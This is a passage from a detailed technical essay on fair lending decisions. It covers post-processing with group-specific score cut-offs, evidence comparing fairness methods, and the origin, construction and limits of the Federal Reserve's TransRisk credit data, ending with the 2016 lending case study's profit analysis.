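These cut-offs are the best the lender can do with its score. A model trained from the start to be fair might do better, since it could use the full credit file. Hardt and colleagues prove that it cannot do better if the score is the Bayes optimal regressor, E[Y | X, A], which is the true chance of repayment given everything in the file and the applicant's group. Even such a score leaves it uncertain whether a given applicant will repay.

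The proof starts with any rule that uses the full file and satisfies the criterion. For each applicant, the lender ignores the applicant's own file, draws at random the file of someone else in the same group with the same score, and applies the rule to that file. People in the same group with the same score have the same chance of repaying, so this new rule, which uses only the score and the group, has the same expected loss and the same error rates in each group as the original. The argument works for equal opportunity, equalized odds and any other criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes.

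The best rule is a cut-off because a lender can improve on any rule that accepts some people with a low chance of repaying while refusing others in the same group with a higher chance. The lender can replace some of the first with just enough of the second to keep the number of accepted repayers constant, and will then accept fewer defaulters. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove a similar result for decisions to detain defendants before trial. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. If defendants who would not reoffend must have the same chance of release in every group, which is equal opportunity in that setting, the best rule uses a different threshold for each group.

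*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the result to partial fairness and to a wide range of criteria that compare one average across groups. The best trade-offs between fairness and performance always use group-specific cut-offs on the chance of success, whether a developer reaches them by pre-, in- or post-processing. For some criteria, though not for equal true positive rates, the best rule accepts people below a cut-off instead of above it. The paper also describes an in-processing method that learned group-specific cut-offs without access to the protected attribute, because other features revealed the group.

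No real score is perfect, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an imperfect one. Let R* be the perfect score and R̂ the lender's. Their distance d_K(R̂, R*) is the largest difference between the two scores' true positive rates or false positive rates, in any group and at any cut-off. If losses range from 0 to 1, then the best fair rule derived from R̂ has an expected loss at most

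2√2 · d_K(R̂, R*)

above that of the best fair rule of any kind. The factor 2 covers the distance the lender may have to move to find a point that both groups can reach, and √2 is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance.

If the two scores' rates never differ by more than one percentage point, the extra loss is at most 0.028. For the lender in the two-group example, whose unit of loss is a $700 default, that is about $20 per applicant, or $4,000 on 200 applicants who bring in a profit of $19,000. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the score is very accurate. The lender also cannot calculate d_K, because it does not know the perfect score.

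In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) require the score to be multicalibrated rather than perfect, which is easier to achieve. A score is multicalibrated if its predicted chances are right on average within each of many overlapping subgroups. They show how to turn a suitably multicalibrated score into a nearly optimal fair rule without further outcome data, even when the protected groups overlap.

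### When post-processing is far from optimal

Woodworth and colleagues give examples in which post-processing fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one fact in the credit file matches it 90% of the time. The two are independent given the outcome. A yes-or-no model trained to make as few mistakes as possible follows group membership whenever the two disagree, so it accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. Because its decisions contain no information beyond group membership, any rule derived from them that satisfies equalized odds must accept everyone with the same probability, and it is wrong half the time. A rule based only on the other fact would also satisfy equalized odds but be wrong only 10% of the time.

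The damage comes from reducing the prediction to yes or no too early. A score would have put the chance of repaying at 99% or 68% for applicants in the favoured group and at 32% or 1% for applicants in the other group, depending on the fact in the file. A separate cut-off for each group, placed between its two values, would recover the fair rule.

However, a score does not always help. In another example, Woodworth and colleagues limit the number of features the model can use. The most accurate model within that limit uses group membership and drops the other feature, and post-processing cannot recover the lost information. A traditional credit score is also restricted, to eight to fifteen features. Race is not one of them, but a feature that closely tracked race could have a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues recommend splitting the data in two, training with an approximate fairness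 constraint on one half and post-processing with the other.

### Comparisons with other methods

Cases like these encouraged the belief that more sophisticated methods would beat post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested it in a large experiment. Hardt is also an author of the 2016 paper, so he was testing a method he had helped to invent. They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws:

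- The competing methods usually allowed some remaining gap between groups, while post-processing had to remove it completely, which costs more accuracy.
- The methods started from different underlying models, so a better result might only reflect a better model.

To fix the first, they wrote a linear program that finds the best cut-offs for equalized odds with any permitted gap. To fix the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which chooses new group cut-offs for a fairness-trained model with no fairness constraint. This shows how accurate the model's underlying score is. For the lender that accepts 90% of repayers in both groups, unprocessing would restore the original cut-offs and the profit of $21,500.

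Cruz and Hardt compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including four ordinary algorithms with no fairness method. They trained 50 versions of each combination in each of 11 experiments on six data sets, for a total of 11,000 models. Five data sets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment, and the sixth came from a survey of medical spending. The main experiments had four racial groups. In each of these, the researchers unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate on validation data, and post-processed that one model to every level of fairness. On separate test data, it matched or beat every other model at every level, within the 95% confidence intervals.

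On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method had helped to train the most accurate unprocessed model. That model's advantage was a better score, but post-processing the score still gave the best trade-offs. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm it was based on.

The results are strong evidence for data like credit files, which are tables of ordinary facts about people. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern algorithms produce nearly optimal scores on this kind of data, which would explain why Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not arise. They did not test images or text, where scores may be further from optimal, and they measured equalized odds, not equal opportunity.

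Later comparisons are more mixed. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that adding a penalty during training gave 83.3% accuracy on a census income data set, compared with 80.3% for post-processing, with a similar remaining gap between men and women. But the area under the ROC curve was also higher, at 90% compared with 84%, so these figures alone don't show whether the penalty is a better way of achieving fairness or just produced a better score. Unprocessing is meant to separate these two explanations. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic data, which was generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Post-processing was the most reliable stage at which to intervene, although one of its three versions gave erratic results. Combining approaches may not help. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*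 (2026), in-processing followed by post-processing usually performed between the two methods used alone.

Sharma and colleagues propose comparing each method with the best achievable trade-off rather than with other methods. They estimate this trade-off using only predicted probabilities and group membership. Their estimated limit was at least as good as the competing methods' results, except in cases they attribute to a method aiming at a different limit.

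Much of the practical evidence concerns ThresholdOptimizer, a version of the 2016 method in the software package Fairlearn. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), it aims to remove the whole gap, often with a significant loss of accuracy. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied it in eight evaluations, including two on lending, with demographic parity and equalized odds as the constraints. It reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where acceptance rates initially differed by more than 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where they differed by less than 5. All five failures among the 14 high-disparity cases reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on held-out data.

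This suggests that the problem was estimation, not the method's logic. With only 50 repayers in a group, as in group 2, an estimated true positive rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points. Cut-offs that equalize the rates exactly on past data will therefore leave them several points apart on new applicants. If the groups' rates were already nearly equal, the adjustment may only add noise.

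The measured loss also depends on the metric. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), threshold optimization reduced the worst-off subgroup's accuracy by 13.3 points but its balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. Balanced accuracy, which the optimizer was designed to maximize, gives repayers and defaulters equal weight.

### The objection to lotteries

A randomized rule can give opposite answers to two applicants with identical files. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) acknowledges that people may see this as unfair, but notes that a reasonably accurate rule generally needs some randomization to achieve exact group fairness. The objection applies mainly to equalized odds, since equal opportunity needs randomization only when many people share a score. The complaint about equal opportunity's fixed cut-offs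 is instead that they hold people of different races to different standards.

Lotteries also give people with different risks of default the same chance of a loan. In the two-group example, the 20 people in group 2 just below the strict cut-off repay 80% of the time and the next 20 repay 60%, yet all 40 have a 75% chance of a loan. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, found a more extreme case in the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, where scores run from 0 to 100. Under equalized odds, a white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 had no chance, though hardly riskier than the one with 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could get by lottery.

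Small and colleagues fix this by replacing the flat probability with a curve that rises smoothly from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one. They then search for cut-offs and curves that keep the groups' error rates equal. In the credit data, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy stayed within about 0.02 percentage points of the original.

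The same kind of change works in the two-group example. The lender could keep accepting everyone in group 2 above the strict cut-off, and give the next 20 people a 90% chance, the 25 after them a 43% chance and the last 40 about a 3% chance. It would still accept 35 repayers and 10 defaulters on average, for the same profit. People more likely to repay would now have a better chance of getting a loan, but the lender would have to offer a few loans to people it previously refused.

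Even with a smoother curve, the decision still depends on chance. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) describes a way to replace a randomized rule with a fixed one that accepts nearly the same overall share of people and usually gives similar people the same answer. A fixed rule would at least give an applicant the same answer each time. Narla found that ThresholdOptimizer's internal randomization gave different results in otherwise identical runs until he fixed the random seed.

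## Where the TransRisk data come from and what they contain

The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used come from a study that Congress ordered in section 215 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission had to find out how credit scoring affected the availability and price of credit and insurance. They had to relate scores to actual losses and check whether the relationship differed between the groups that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects. Congress also wanted to know whether particular factors in the scoring models hurt those groups, and whether other factors could predict equally well with less harm. The Commission studied insurance, and the Federal Reserve studied credit.

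Credit files do not record race, and federal law generally forbids lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications. The Federal Reserve therefore had to combine records from two sources that had never been joined before.

### Joining credit records to Social Security records

The credit records came from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies. The Federal Reserve already had a random sample of 301,536 people's records as they stood on June 30, 2003, about one in 657 in the country. The sample covered about 3.7 million credit accounts. TransUnion then supplied the same people's records as of December 31, 2004. By that date, 15,743 of them no longer had an active record, in some cases because they had died.

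The data on race came from the Social Security Administration, which asks about race on the application for a Social Security card. TransUnion sent the agency the names and Social Security numbers of the people in the sample. The agency sent the Federal Reserve their race, sex, and date and place of birth, without the names. The agency never received the credit data, and TransUnion never received the data on race. The agency found records for almost 80% of the people in the sample, and for 90% of those who had a credit score.

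The public tables that fairness researchers use cover 174,047 people, or 58% of the sample. The Federal Reserve's counts by race show why the tables leave out the rest.

| | In the sample | With both commercial scores | With a clear outcome | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (not Hispanic) | 162,932 | 148,568 | 133,165 | 82% |
| Black | 25,937 | 21,368 | 18,274 | 70% |
| Hispanic | 19,446 | 16,950 | 14,702 | 76% |
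| Asian | 9,675 | 8,820 | 7,906 | 82% |
| American Indian | 441 | 409 | 366 | 83% |
| Race unknown | 83,106 | 36,352 | 26,024 | 31% |
| All | 301,536 | 232,467 | 200,437 | 66% |

(The groups in the first column add up to one more than the published total.)

The first cut removed 69,069 people who lacked one or both of two commercial scores, TransUnion's TransRisk score and VantageScore, which the three agencies developed together. Of these, 51,517 had neither score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Another 17,533 had a TransRisk score but no VantageScore, which had stricter eligibility rules. The cut removed them even though the public tables use only TransRisk.

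The second cut removed 32,030 people whose payment behavior over the next 18 months the Federal Reserve could not classify as good or bad, leaving 200,437. The public tables leave out the 26,024 people of unknown race and the 366 American Indians, a group so small that the Federal Reserve advises caution with estimates for it. The remaining four groups have 133,165, 18,274, 14,702 and 7,906 people, for a total of 174,047.

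The two cuts removed 30% of the black people in the sample but only 18% of the white people, largely because black people were twice as likely to have no score. Hispanic people were underrepresented even before the cuts. They made up 13.9% of American adults but only 8.9% of the people in the full sample whose race was known, and 8.4% of those left after the cuts.

### Assigning race from old application forms

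The race question on the Social Security form is optional, but the agency had an answer for almost 97% of the people it matched. The change in the choices in 1981 was a harder problem. Before then, applicants could choose white, black or other. From 1981, the choices were Asian (including Pacific Islander), Hispanic, black but not Hispanic, North American Indian or Alaskan Native, and white but not Hispanic. About 40% of the people had answered the old question. A Mexican American who got a card in 1965, for example, might appear in the records as white or as other.

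About half the people in the sample had applied more than once, perhaps because they had lost a card or changed their name. The Federal Reserve generally used their latest answer. For people who had applied only before 1981, it had to estimate what they would have chosen on the new form, and it used a multinomial logistic model, which gives each person a probability for each choice. Its staff fitted the model to people who applied between 1981 and 1985, because these applicants were the closest in age to those with old forms.

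The model used a person's age, sex and country of origin from the Social Security records, and the racial makeup of their neighborhood from the 2000 census. It also used ethnicity, language, religion and marital status from a commercial data company, which had inferred most of these from people's names and where they lived. The staff grouped people by age, sex and marital status, fitted a separate regression for each nonwhite choice within each group, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

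The model could not reassign anyone from white to black, or from black to white or Native American. Someone who had chosen "other" could be assigned to any of the five groups. The staff checked the model against people who had filled in both versions of the form. They would have preferred to fit it to those people directly, but only 4,187 of them had chosen "other" the first time, and people who apply again may not be typical.

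As a result, the race labels are more reliable for some groups than for others. Among people who applied only before 1981, those labeled black or white had, with a few exceptions, chosen that category themselves. The model assigned all the Hispanic and Asian labels for these applicants, based partly on surname and address. Responsibly's notebook describes race in these data as self-reported, which is only partly true for Hispanic and Asian people.

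The Federal Reserve also tried a cruder method that ignores the forms. If 30% of the adults on a census block are black, each person living there counts toward the black average with a weight of 30%. This reduced the measured gap between the average scores of white and black people from 28.4 points to 15.1, because most blocks are mixed and the method partly averages the groups together. Anyone who estimates racial gaps from addresses alone could miss nearly half the gap in the same way. The public tables use the Social Security labels, as the "ssa" in the file names listed by Responsibly indicates.

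### A score for existing customers

The score's full name is the TransRisk Account Management Score. TransUnion designed it to predict whether at least one of a person's existing accounts would become seriously delinquent. Lenders use account-management scores to adjust credit limits and interest rates for existing customers, and the industry builds other models for new applicants. The lender in the fairness literature uses TransRisk for a different purpose, deciding which applicants get a loan.

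TransRisk has one advantage over the other two scores in the study. TransUnion finished it before June 2003, so the later outcomes used to judge it could not have influenced it. The other two, VantageScore and a score the Federal Reserve built, came from models fitted to data from about the same months as those outcomes.

To compare the three scores, the Federal Reserve converted each one into a rank from 0 to 100 among the 232,467 people who had all three. On each score, the person 5% of the way up from the lowest got a 5, the person 10% of the way up got a 10, and so on, with linear interpolation in between. A score of 50 is therefore the median, and a person who gains 5 points has moved past 5% of the population. In the whole population the scores have a mean of 50.1 and a standard deviation of 28.9, as expected for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100.

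A rank preserves the order of people but not the size of the differences between them. These differences can be recovered for the Federal Reserve's own score, because its raw value is 1,000 times the predicted chance of a good outcome and the table for converting between raw values and ranks is public. Moving from rank 20 to rank 30 raises the predicted chance from about 33% to about 59%, while moving from rank 80 to rank 90 raises it only from 98.7% to 99.9%. The significance of a 10-point gap between two groups or two cut-offs therefore depends on where it lies on the scale.

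The ranks also reflect a single point in time. Over the following 18 months, 17% of people gained at least 10 points on the TransRisk scale and another 17% lost at least 10.

No such conversion table exists for TransRisk, because the Federal Reserve did not know how TransUnion had scaled the original. This is awkward for later papers that present the data on a scale from 300 to 850. According to the Federal Reserve, that is the range of the Classic FICO score, while VantageScore ran from 501 to 990 and another FICO version from 150 to 950. How the later papers got from ranks to 300–850 is not established. There are at least two possible methods:

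- Multiply the rank by 5.5 and add 300. This puts the median person at 575 and spreads people evenly along the scale, as real scores do not.
- Give each rank the FICO score that has the same percentage of Americans below it. This produces a realistic scale, but assumes that FICO and TransRisk put people in the same order.

Neither method recovers anybody's actual score, so a cut-off of 620 in such a paper may be quite different from a cut-off of 620 at a bank.

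### Whether it is a FICO score

Researchers usually call these tables "the FICO dataset". Responsibly attributes the name to TransRisk being based on a proprietary model created by FICO, but cites no document from FICO or TransUnion. The Federal Reserve describes TransRisk as the product of TransUnion's own proprietary model. According to the Federal Reserve, Fair Isaac introduced the FICO score in the 1980s, and the three credit-reporting agencies later developed their own general-purpose scores. The Federal Reserve also refers readers to FICO's published national distribution and warns that scores from other models may be distributed differently.

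"TransRisk data" is the safer name, because the people who built the data treated FICO and the agencies' scores as separate products. The two accounts could both be true if, for example, TransUnion had licensed part of its model from Fair Isaac, but nothing in the 2007 report supports that.

The difference between TransRisk and FICO scores may not matter much for broad comparisons between groups. The Federal Reserve found that 30.1% of black people were in the lowest tenth of the population by TransRisk, 30.2% by VantageScore and 30.3% by its own score. The figures for white people were 7.8%, 7.5% and 7.6%. The study did not include a FICO score, but one would probably give a similar result, because these three models were based on similar credit records and gave nearly the same result.

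### What counts as a default

In the public tables, Y = 0 means that a person had serious trouble with any account at all. The Federal Reserve calls this the any-account measure, and its staff built it in two steps. First they graded each account by its worst moment between June 30, 2003, and December 31, 2004:

- A bad account was at least 90 days late, or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a charge-off, which is when the lender writes the debt off as a loss.
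- A good account was never late and showed no other sign of trouble.
- Everything in between was indeterminate, for example an account 30 or 60 days late.

The staff then classified each person as good, bad or indeterminate. A person was bad if they had at least one bad account, a new public record, such as a court judgment over money, or a new debt with a collection agency. A person was good if they had no new public records or collections and all their accounts were good, though one account could have been up to 30 days late. Everyone else was indeterminate and is not included in the repayment figures. The measure ignores collections under $100 and anything to do with alimony or child support.

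It covers accounts that were open when the period began and accounts opened in the following six months. Lenders usually close an account once it is seriously delinquent, so most debts that had already gone bad by June 2003 don't count. The period lasted 18 months because of a deadline Congress set. The industry more often uses 24 months, which would have caught more defaults.

This definition is strict. The people with clear outcomes had about 15 accounts each on average, and someone who paid 14 of them perfectly but fell 90 days behind on a store card counts as a defaulter. So does someone who never missed a loan payment but left a $150 medical bill unpaid until it went to a collection agency. By this measure, 28.0% of people defaulted within 18 months. When the Federal Reserve looked at individual new accounts, excluding types that lenders tend to report only when something goes wrong,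 3.4% went bad. A simulation that treats Y = 0 as "would not repay this loan" therefore has a much higher default rate than typical new loans would.

TransUnion designed the TransRisk score to predict trouble on existing accounts, but the any-account outcome measure also includes new accounts, public records and collections.

The timing of defaults is also uncertain. For an account in serious trouble, the credit record often gives only the date of the last missed payment, so the staff could not always tell whether it had gone bad before or after June 2003 and had to use rules they call somewhat arbitrary. If an old default is wrongly dated to the later period, it may count twice, once by lowering the person's score and again as the outcome that the score seems to have predicted. The Federal Reserve warns that such errors can create a spurious correlation. They could be common among accounts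 that look new. When the staff excluded student loans and utility, medical and factoring accounts, which are especially prone to this problem, they removed only about 10% of new accounts but more than half of the bad new accounts. ROC curves drawn from the public tables may therefore make the score look somewhat more accurate than it was.

### The groups' scores

The Federal Reserve published the mean, median and spread of TransRisk scores for each group. The last two columns below are sums of its figures for each tenth of the population.

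| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | In the lowest fifth | In the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 | 55.6 | 26.2 | 12% | 58% |
| White | 54.0 | 55.0 | 28.7 | 16% | 55% |
| Hispanic | 38.2 | 33.8 | 26.0 | 30% | 31% |
| Black | 25.6 | 19.8 | 22.8 | 53% | 15% |

Half of the black people score below 19.8, which puts them in roughly the bottom fifth of the whole population. The group's mean is higher than its median because a minority score much higher. Scores vary widely within each group, and white people's scores vary almost as much as those of the whole population, whose standard deviation is 28.9.

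These statistics include everyone with both commercial scores, for example 21,368 black people rather than the 18,274 who also had a clear outcome.

### From the public files to densities

The public data consist of three small files, which Responsibly loads with code based on Hardt's own. One gives the cumulative distribution of scores in each group (the percentage of people at or below each score) in half-point steps. Another gives the percentage of people at each score who defaulted, which the code subtracts from 100 to get the repayment curve. The third gives the number of people in each group. The files contain no individual records and no ages, incomes or other facts from the credit file, so a researcher can use them to choose cut-offs but not to train a new score.

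Calculating true positive rates requires the distribution of repayers' scores. None of the files gives this directly, but a researcher can derive it in three steps. Let F(r) be the share of a group with scores up to r, and s(r) the share of people at score r who repay.

1. Subtract each entry in the cumulative distribution from the next. The result, f(r) = F(r) − F(r − 0.5), is the share of the group at score r.
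2. Multiply by the repayment curve. f(r) × s(r) is the share of the group who are at score r and also repay.
3. Divide by the group's base rate π.

By Bayes' rule, the result is the outcome-conditional density for repayers:

P(R = r | Y = 1, A) = f(r) × s(r) / π.

The density for defaulters is f(r) × (1 − s(r)) / (1 − π). Responsibly calculates the base rate, π, by summing f(r) × s(r) over all scores, so each density sums to 1. Strictly speaking, these are shares of people at each half-point step, but they are usually called densities.

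Take black people with a score of 1. According to Responsibly, 5.33% of the group score 1 or less and 1.19% score 0.5 or less, so f(1) is 4.14%. Only 1.20% of the people at this score repay. The Federal Reserve puts the default rate for the whole group at 65.9%, which makes the base rate 34.1%. The calculation for repayers is

0.0414 × 0.0120 / 0.341 ≈ 0.0015,

so about 0.15% of black repayers have a score of 1. For defaulters it is 0.0414 × 0.9880 / 0.659, or about 6.2%.

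The table below shows the same calculation for 10,000 black people, of whom 3,410 repay and 6,590 default.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 98.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People at this score | 414 | 6 |
| Share of them who repay | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Repayers at this score | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| As a share of all repayers | 0.15% | 0.17% |
| Defaulters at this score | 409 | 0.1 |
| As a share of all defaulters | 6.2% | 0.001% |

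A black repayer is about as likely to have a score of 1 as a score of 98.5, even though almost no one with the lower score repays and almost everyone with the higher score does. This is because so many more black people have the lower score that the few who repay are about as numerous as the repayers with the higher score. The repayment curve alone therefore can't show how a group's repayers are distributed across scores.

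Adding up these densities gives the ROC curve. For example, a lender that refuses everyone with a score of 2 or less turns away 7.9% of the black group. Adding up the five steps from 0 to 2 shows that these people include 0.3% of the group's repayers and 11.8% of its defaulters. The true positive rate is therefore 99.7% and the false positive rate 88.2%, which gives one point near the top right corner of the curve. The code repeats this for every score and group. The library's documentation swaps the descriptions of the two rates, but the code computes them correctly.

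In the tables, every group has more than three times as many people with a score of 1 as with a score of 0.5 or 1.5, presumably because many people shared the same original score. A plot of the raw differences therefore has spikes. If a cut-off falls on a spike, reaching an exact true positive rate requires a lottery to choose which people with that score to accept.

The published repayment curve must be a smoothed or interpolated version of the actual counts. About 11 Asian people had a score of 0.5, and the table lists their repayment rate as 5.5%, but no whole number of repayers out of 11 gives that rate. The rates also rise in equal steps at both ends of the scale in every group.

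The files also seem to combine two sets of people. The group sizes and repayment rates cover only people with clear outcomes, while the cumulative distributions, like the averages, appear to include everyone with both scores. Multiplying the repayment rates by the distributions therefore assumes that people without clear outcomes would have repaid at the same rate as others in their group with the same score. About 14% of the black people with scores had no clear outcome, compared with 10% of the white people, so the assumption applies to a larger share of the black group. The choice of set makes little difference to the relative sizes of the groups, since black people are 10.5% of the four groups by one count and 10.9% by the other.

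## The 2016 lending case study

Hardt, Price and Srebro tested their criterion on an imaginary lender that knows only each applicant's TransRisk score and race. The inputs are the size, score distribution and repayment curve of each of four groups (Asian, black, Hispanic and white). Everyone in the tables counts as an applicant, so the tables also show outcomes for people the lender would refuse.

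Hardt and colleagues derive the lender's costs from a rule of thumb, citing a website for the claim that lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan. In their version of the data, where scores run from 300 to 850, 82% of people at that score avoid any-account default. They therefore assume that the lender breaks even at 82%, so that accepting a defaulter costs 82/18 times as much as refusing a repayer.

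If a lender earns 18 units on a repaid loan and loses 82 on a default, it earns an average of 17 units on an applicant with a 99% chance of repaying. It loses an average of 2 units on an applicant with an 80% chance and 32 on one with a 50% chance, almost as much as it earns on two applicants with a 99% chance.

### Five rules and their profits

The paper compares five ways of setting the cut-offs.

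| Rule | How the lender sets its cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| One cut-off ("race blind") | The score at which 82% of all people repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separate cut-offs that accept the same share of each group's repayers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cut-offs per group with a lottery in between, so that repayers have equal chances across groups and so do defaulters | 80.2% |
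| Demographic parity | Separate cut-offs that accept the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Many sets of cut-offs satisfy each of the last three rules, so the lender picks the most profitable set. Under equalized odds, different pairs of cut-offs can produce the same error rates, so Hardt and colleagues chose the pair that puts the fewest people in the lottery. Within each group, the equal opportunity cut-off and the average equalized odds cut-off lie between the maximum profit and demographic parity cut-offs.

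### Why the rules come out in this order

Ignoring race costs the lender only 0.7% of its profit because the groups' repayment curves are fairly close together. The Federal Reserve found that black people defaulted 5.6 percentage points more often than their TransRisk scores predicted and Hispanic people 1.7 points more often, while white people defaulted 1.0 point less often and Asian people 2.1 points less often. A lender with a single cut-off therefore accepts some black applicants slightly below break-even and refuses some Asian and white applicants slightly above it. Each of these decisions costs the lender little, since lending to an applicant two points from break-even gains or loses only 2 units.

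Demographic parity forces the lender much further from break-even because the groups' repayment rates differ so much: 34.1% for black people, 58.0% for Hispanic people, 77.4% for white people and 81.8% for Asian people. Suppose the lender accepts half of every group. Out of 100 black people it accepts 50, of whom at most 34 would repay, so it loses at least 16 × 82 − 34 × 18 = 700 units on them. Out of 100 white people it turns away at least 27 of the 77 who would repay. Accepting a larger share of every group would turn away fewer white people who would repay, but increase the loss on black people.

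Under equal opportunity, the lender only has to approve the same fraction of the 34 repayers in one group as of the 77 in another. It still has to lend below break-even in some groups, but how far below depends on how well the score identifies repayers in those groups. Equal opportunity reduces profit by 7.2%, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

The relative sizes of the groups also limit the lender's loss of profit. The tables contain about 103,000 white repayers and 6,200 black ones, so lowering the white acceptance rate costs the lender much more than raising the black rate. Suppose there were only these two groups, and the lender lowered the black cut-off until the marginal applicant had a 50% chance of repaying. To minimize its total loss, it would have to raise the white cut-off only until the marginal applicant's chance rose from 82% to about 85%. A lender with as many black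 repayers as white ones would adjust the two cut-offs much more evenly, and its profit would fall by a different percentage.

Equalized odds reduces the lender's profit by 19.8%, more than twice the reduction under equal opportunity. The lender can't benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white applicants, because its decisions for every group must be as inaccurate as those for the group where the score is least accurate.

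All these percentages refer to profit on the loans before the lender pays for staff, premises or advertising. If these overheads came to half the maximum profit, the 7.2% loss under equal opportunity would be 14.4% of the profit left after overheads, and the loss under demographic parity would be about 60%.

### The groups' ROC curves

The score predicts most accurately for white people, according to the ROC curves that Hardt and colleagues plot for the four groups. It is less accurate for Asian people, even though they have the highest average score and base rate. Under equal opportunity, the lender therefore accepts a larger share of defaulters in the groups with lower curves.

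A group can have a lower curve even if the model is no worse for that group. In the earlier example of groups L and H, every person's score equals their true chance of repayment, yet the area under the curve is 0.83 for L and 0.80 for H. People in H have more similar chances of repayment, so they are harder to rank. If a similar effect explains part of the gap between the TransRisk curves, correcting a bias in the model would not close that part. The lender would need new information that separates repayers from defaulters within the group.

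### Who gets the loans

Under both the maximum profit rule and the single cut-off, black repayers find it much harder to get a loan than other repayers. The Federal Reserve's score distributions give a rough idea of the gap. If the common cut-off is at rank 40 on the 0–100 scale, and 82% of people at that rank repay, the lender accepts about 70% of Asian people, 65% of white people, 42% of Hispanic people and 22% of black people. Of every 100 black people, 34 would repay, so even if all 22 who were accepted repaid, the lender would reach only 64% of black repayers. White people repay slightly more often than their scores predict, so at least 82% of those accepted would repay. Of every 100 white people, the lender would therefore reach at least 53 of the 77 repayers, or 69%. The real gap would be wider than these five points, because some of the accepted black applicants would default and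 well over 82% of the accepted white applicants would repay.

The maximum profit rule is probably somewhat harsher on black applicants than the single cut-off. If black people repay less often than others with the same score, their repayment rate reaches 82% at a higher score. A ban on separate cut-offs would therefore help them a little, at almost no cost to this lender. Hardt and colleagues still consider the protection weak, partly because a lender that can infer race from its other data can reproduce the maximum profit rule.

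Compared with the single cut-off, equal opportunity benefits black repayers most. White repayers lose a little because the lender offsets its new losses by being slightly stricter with its largest group of borrowers. Minority defaulters also get loans more easily than white defaulters, which could harm as well as help them, depending on how a default affects their finances.

Under equal opportunity, white people who would default have a harder time getting a loan than minority defaulters. Hardt and colleagues describe the complaint behind equalized odds as one on behalf of these white defaulters. Equalized odds is a stricter criterion that removes the difference, but doing so makes the lender more cautious in general, so repayers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

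Under demographic parity, black applicants who would repay are more likely to get a loan than repayers in the other groups. If the lender accepts half of each group, it can accept at most 50 of the 77 repayers in every 100 white applicants, or 65%. Every 100 black applicants include only 34 repayers, so 50 loans are enough for all of them, and repayers tend to have higher scores, which puts them among the first accepted. At least 16 of those 50 loans go to people who will default.

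### Changing the break-even point

The four percentages apply only to a lender that breaks even at 82%. Hardt and colleagues also plot the profit shares for other break-even points. Responsibly's notebook reruns the five rules for a lender that loses five times as much from a default as from rejecting someone who would have repaid. That lender breaks even at 83.3%, which is too close to 82% to test much how the results depend on the break-even point.

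At low break-even points, the choice of rule has little effect on profit. If a lender breaks even when 20% of borrowers repay, it loses a quarter as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The tables contain about 124,300 repayers and 49,750 defaulters. Lending to all of them satisfies every fairness criterion and earns 124,300 − 49,750/4, or about 111,900, counting one unit for each repaid loan. No rule could earn more than 124,300, so the lender can earn at least about 90% of the maximum under any of the criteria.

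The effect of a larger change in the break-even point is easiest to calculate for a lender whose score predicts default perfectly. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect predictor, so only demographic parity would reduce this lender's profit. The group sizes and default rates published by the Federal Reserve are enough to calculate the loss. With a break-even point of 82%, the lender's best option under demographic parity is to accept 58.0% of every group, which is the Hispanic base rate. With a break-even point of 50%, its best option is to accept 77.4%, the white base rate.

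| Accepted under demographic parity with a perfect score | Break-even 82%: repayers and defaulters | Break-even 50%: repayers and defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77,236 and 0 | 103,070 and 0 |
| Black | 6,231 and 4,368 | 6,231 and 7,913 |
| Hispanic | 8,527 and 0 | 8,527 and 2,852 |
| Asian | 4,585 and 0 | 6,119 and 0 |
| All | 96,579 and 4,368 | 123,947 and 10,765 |
| Loss per defaulter, in repaid loans | 82/18 ≈ 4.56 | 1 |
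| Profit, in repaid loans | 76,700 | 113,200 |
| Share of the 124,300 earned with no constraint | 62% | 91% |

Under demographic parity, a lender that needs an 82% repayment rate to break even turns away about 25,800 white applicants who would repay, because accepting them would require it to accept more black and Hispanic applicants who would default. With a break-even rate of 50%, the lender accepts those white applicants and more than twice as many defaulters as it does at 82%. The cost of demographic parity falls from 38% of profit to 9%, although the applicants and their behavior are the same.

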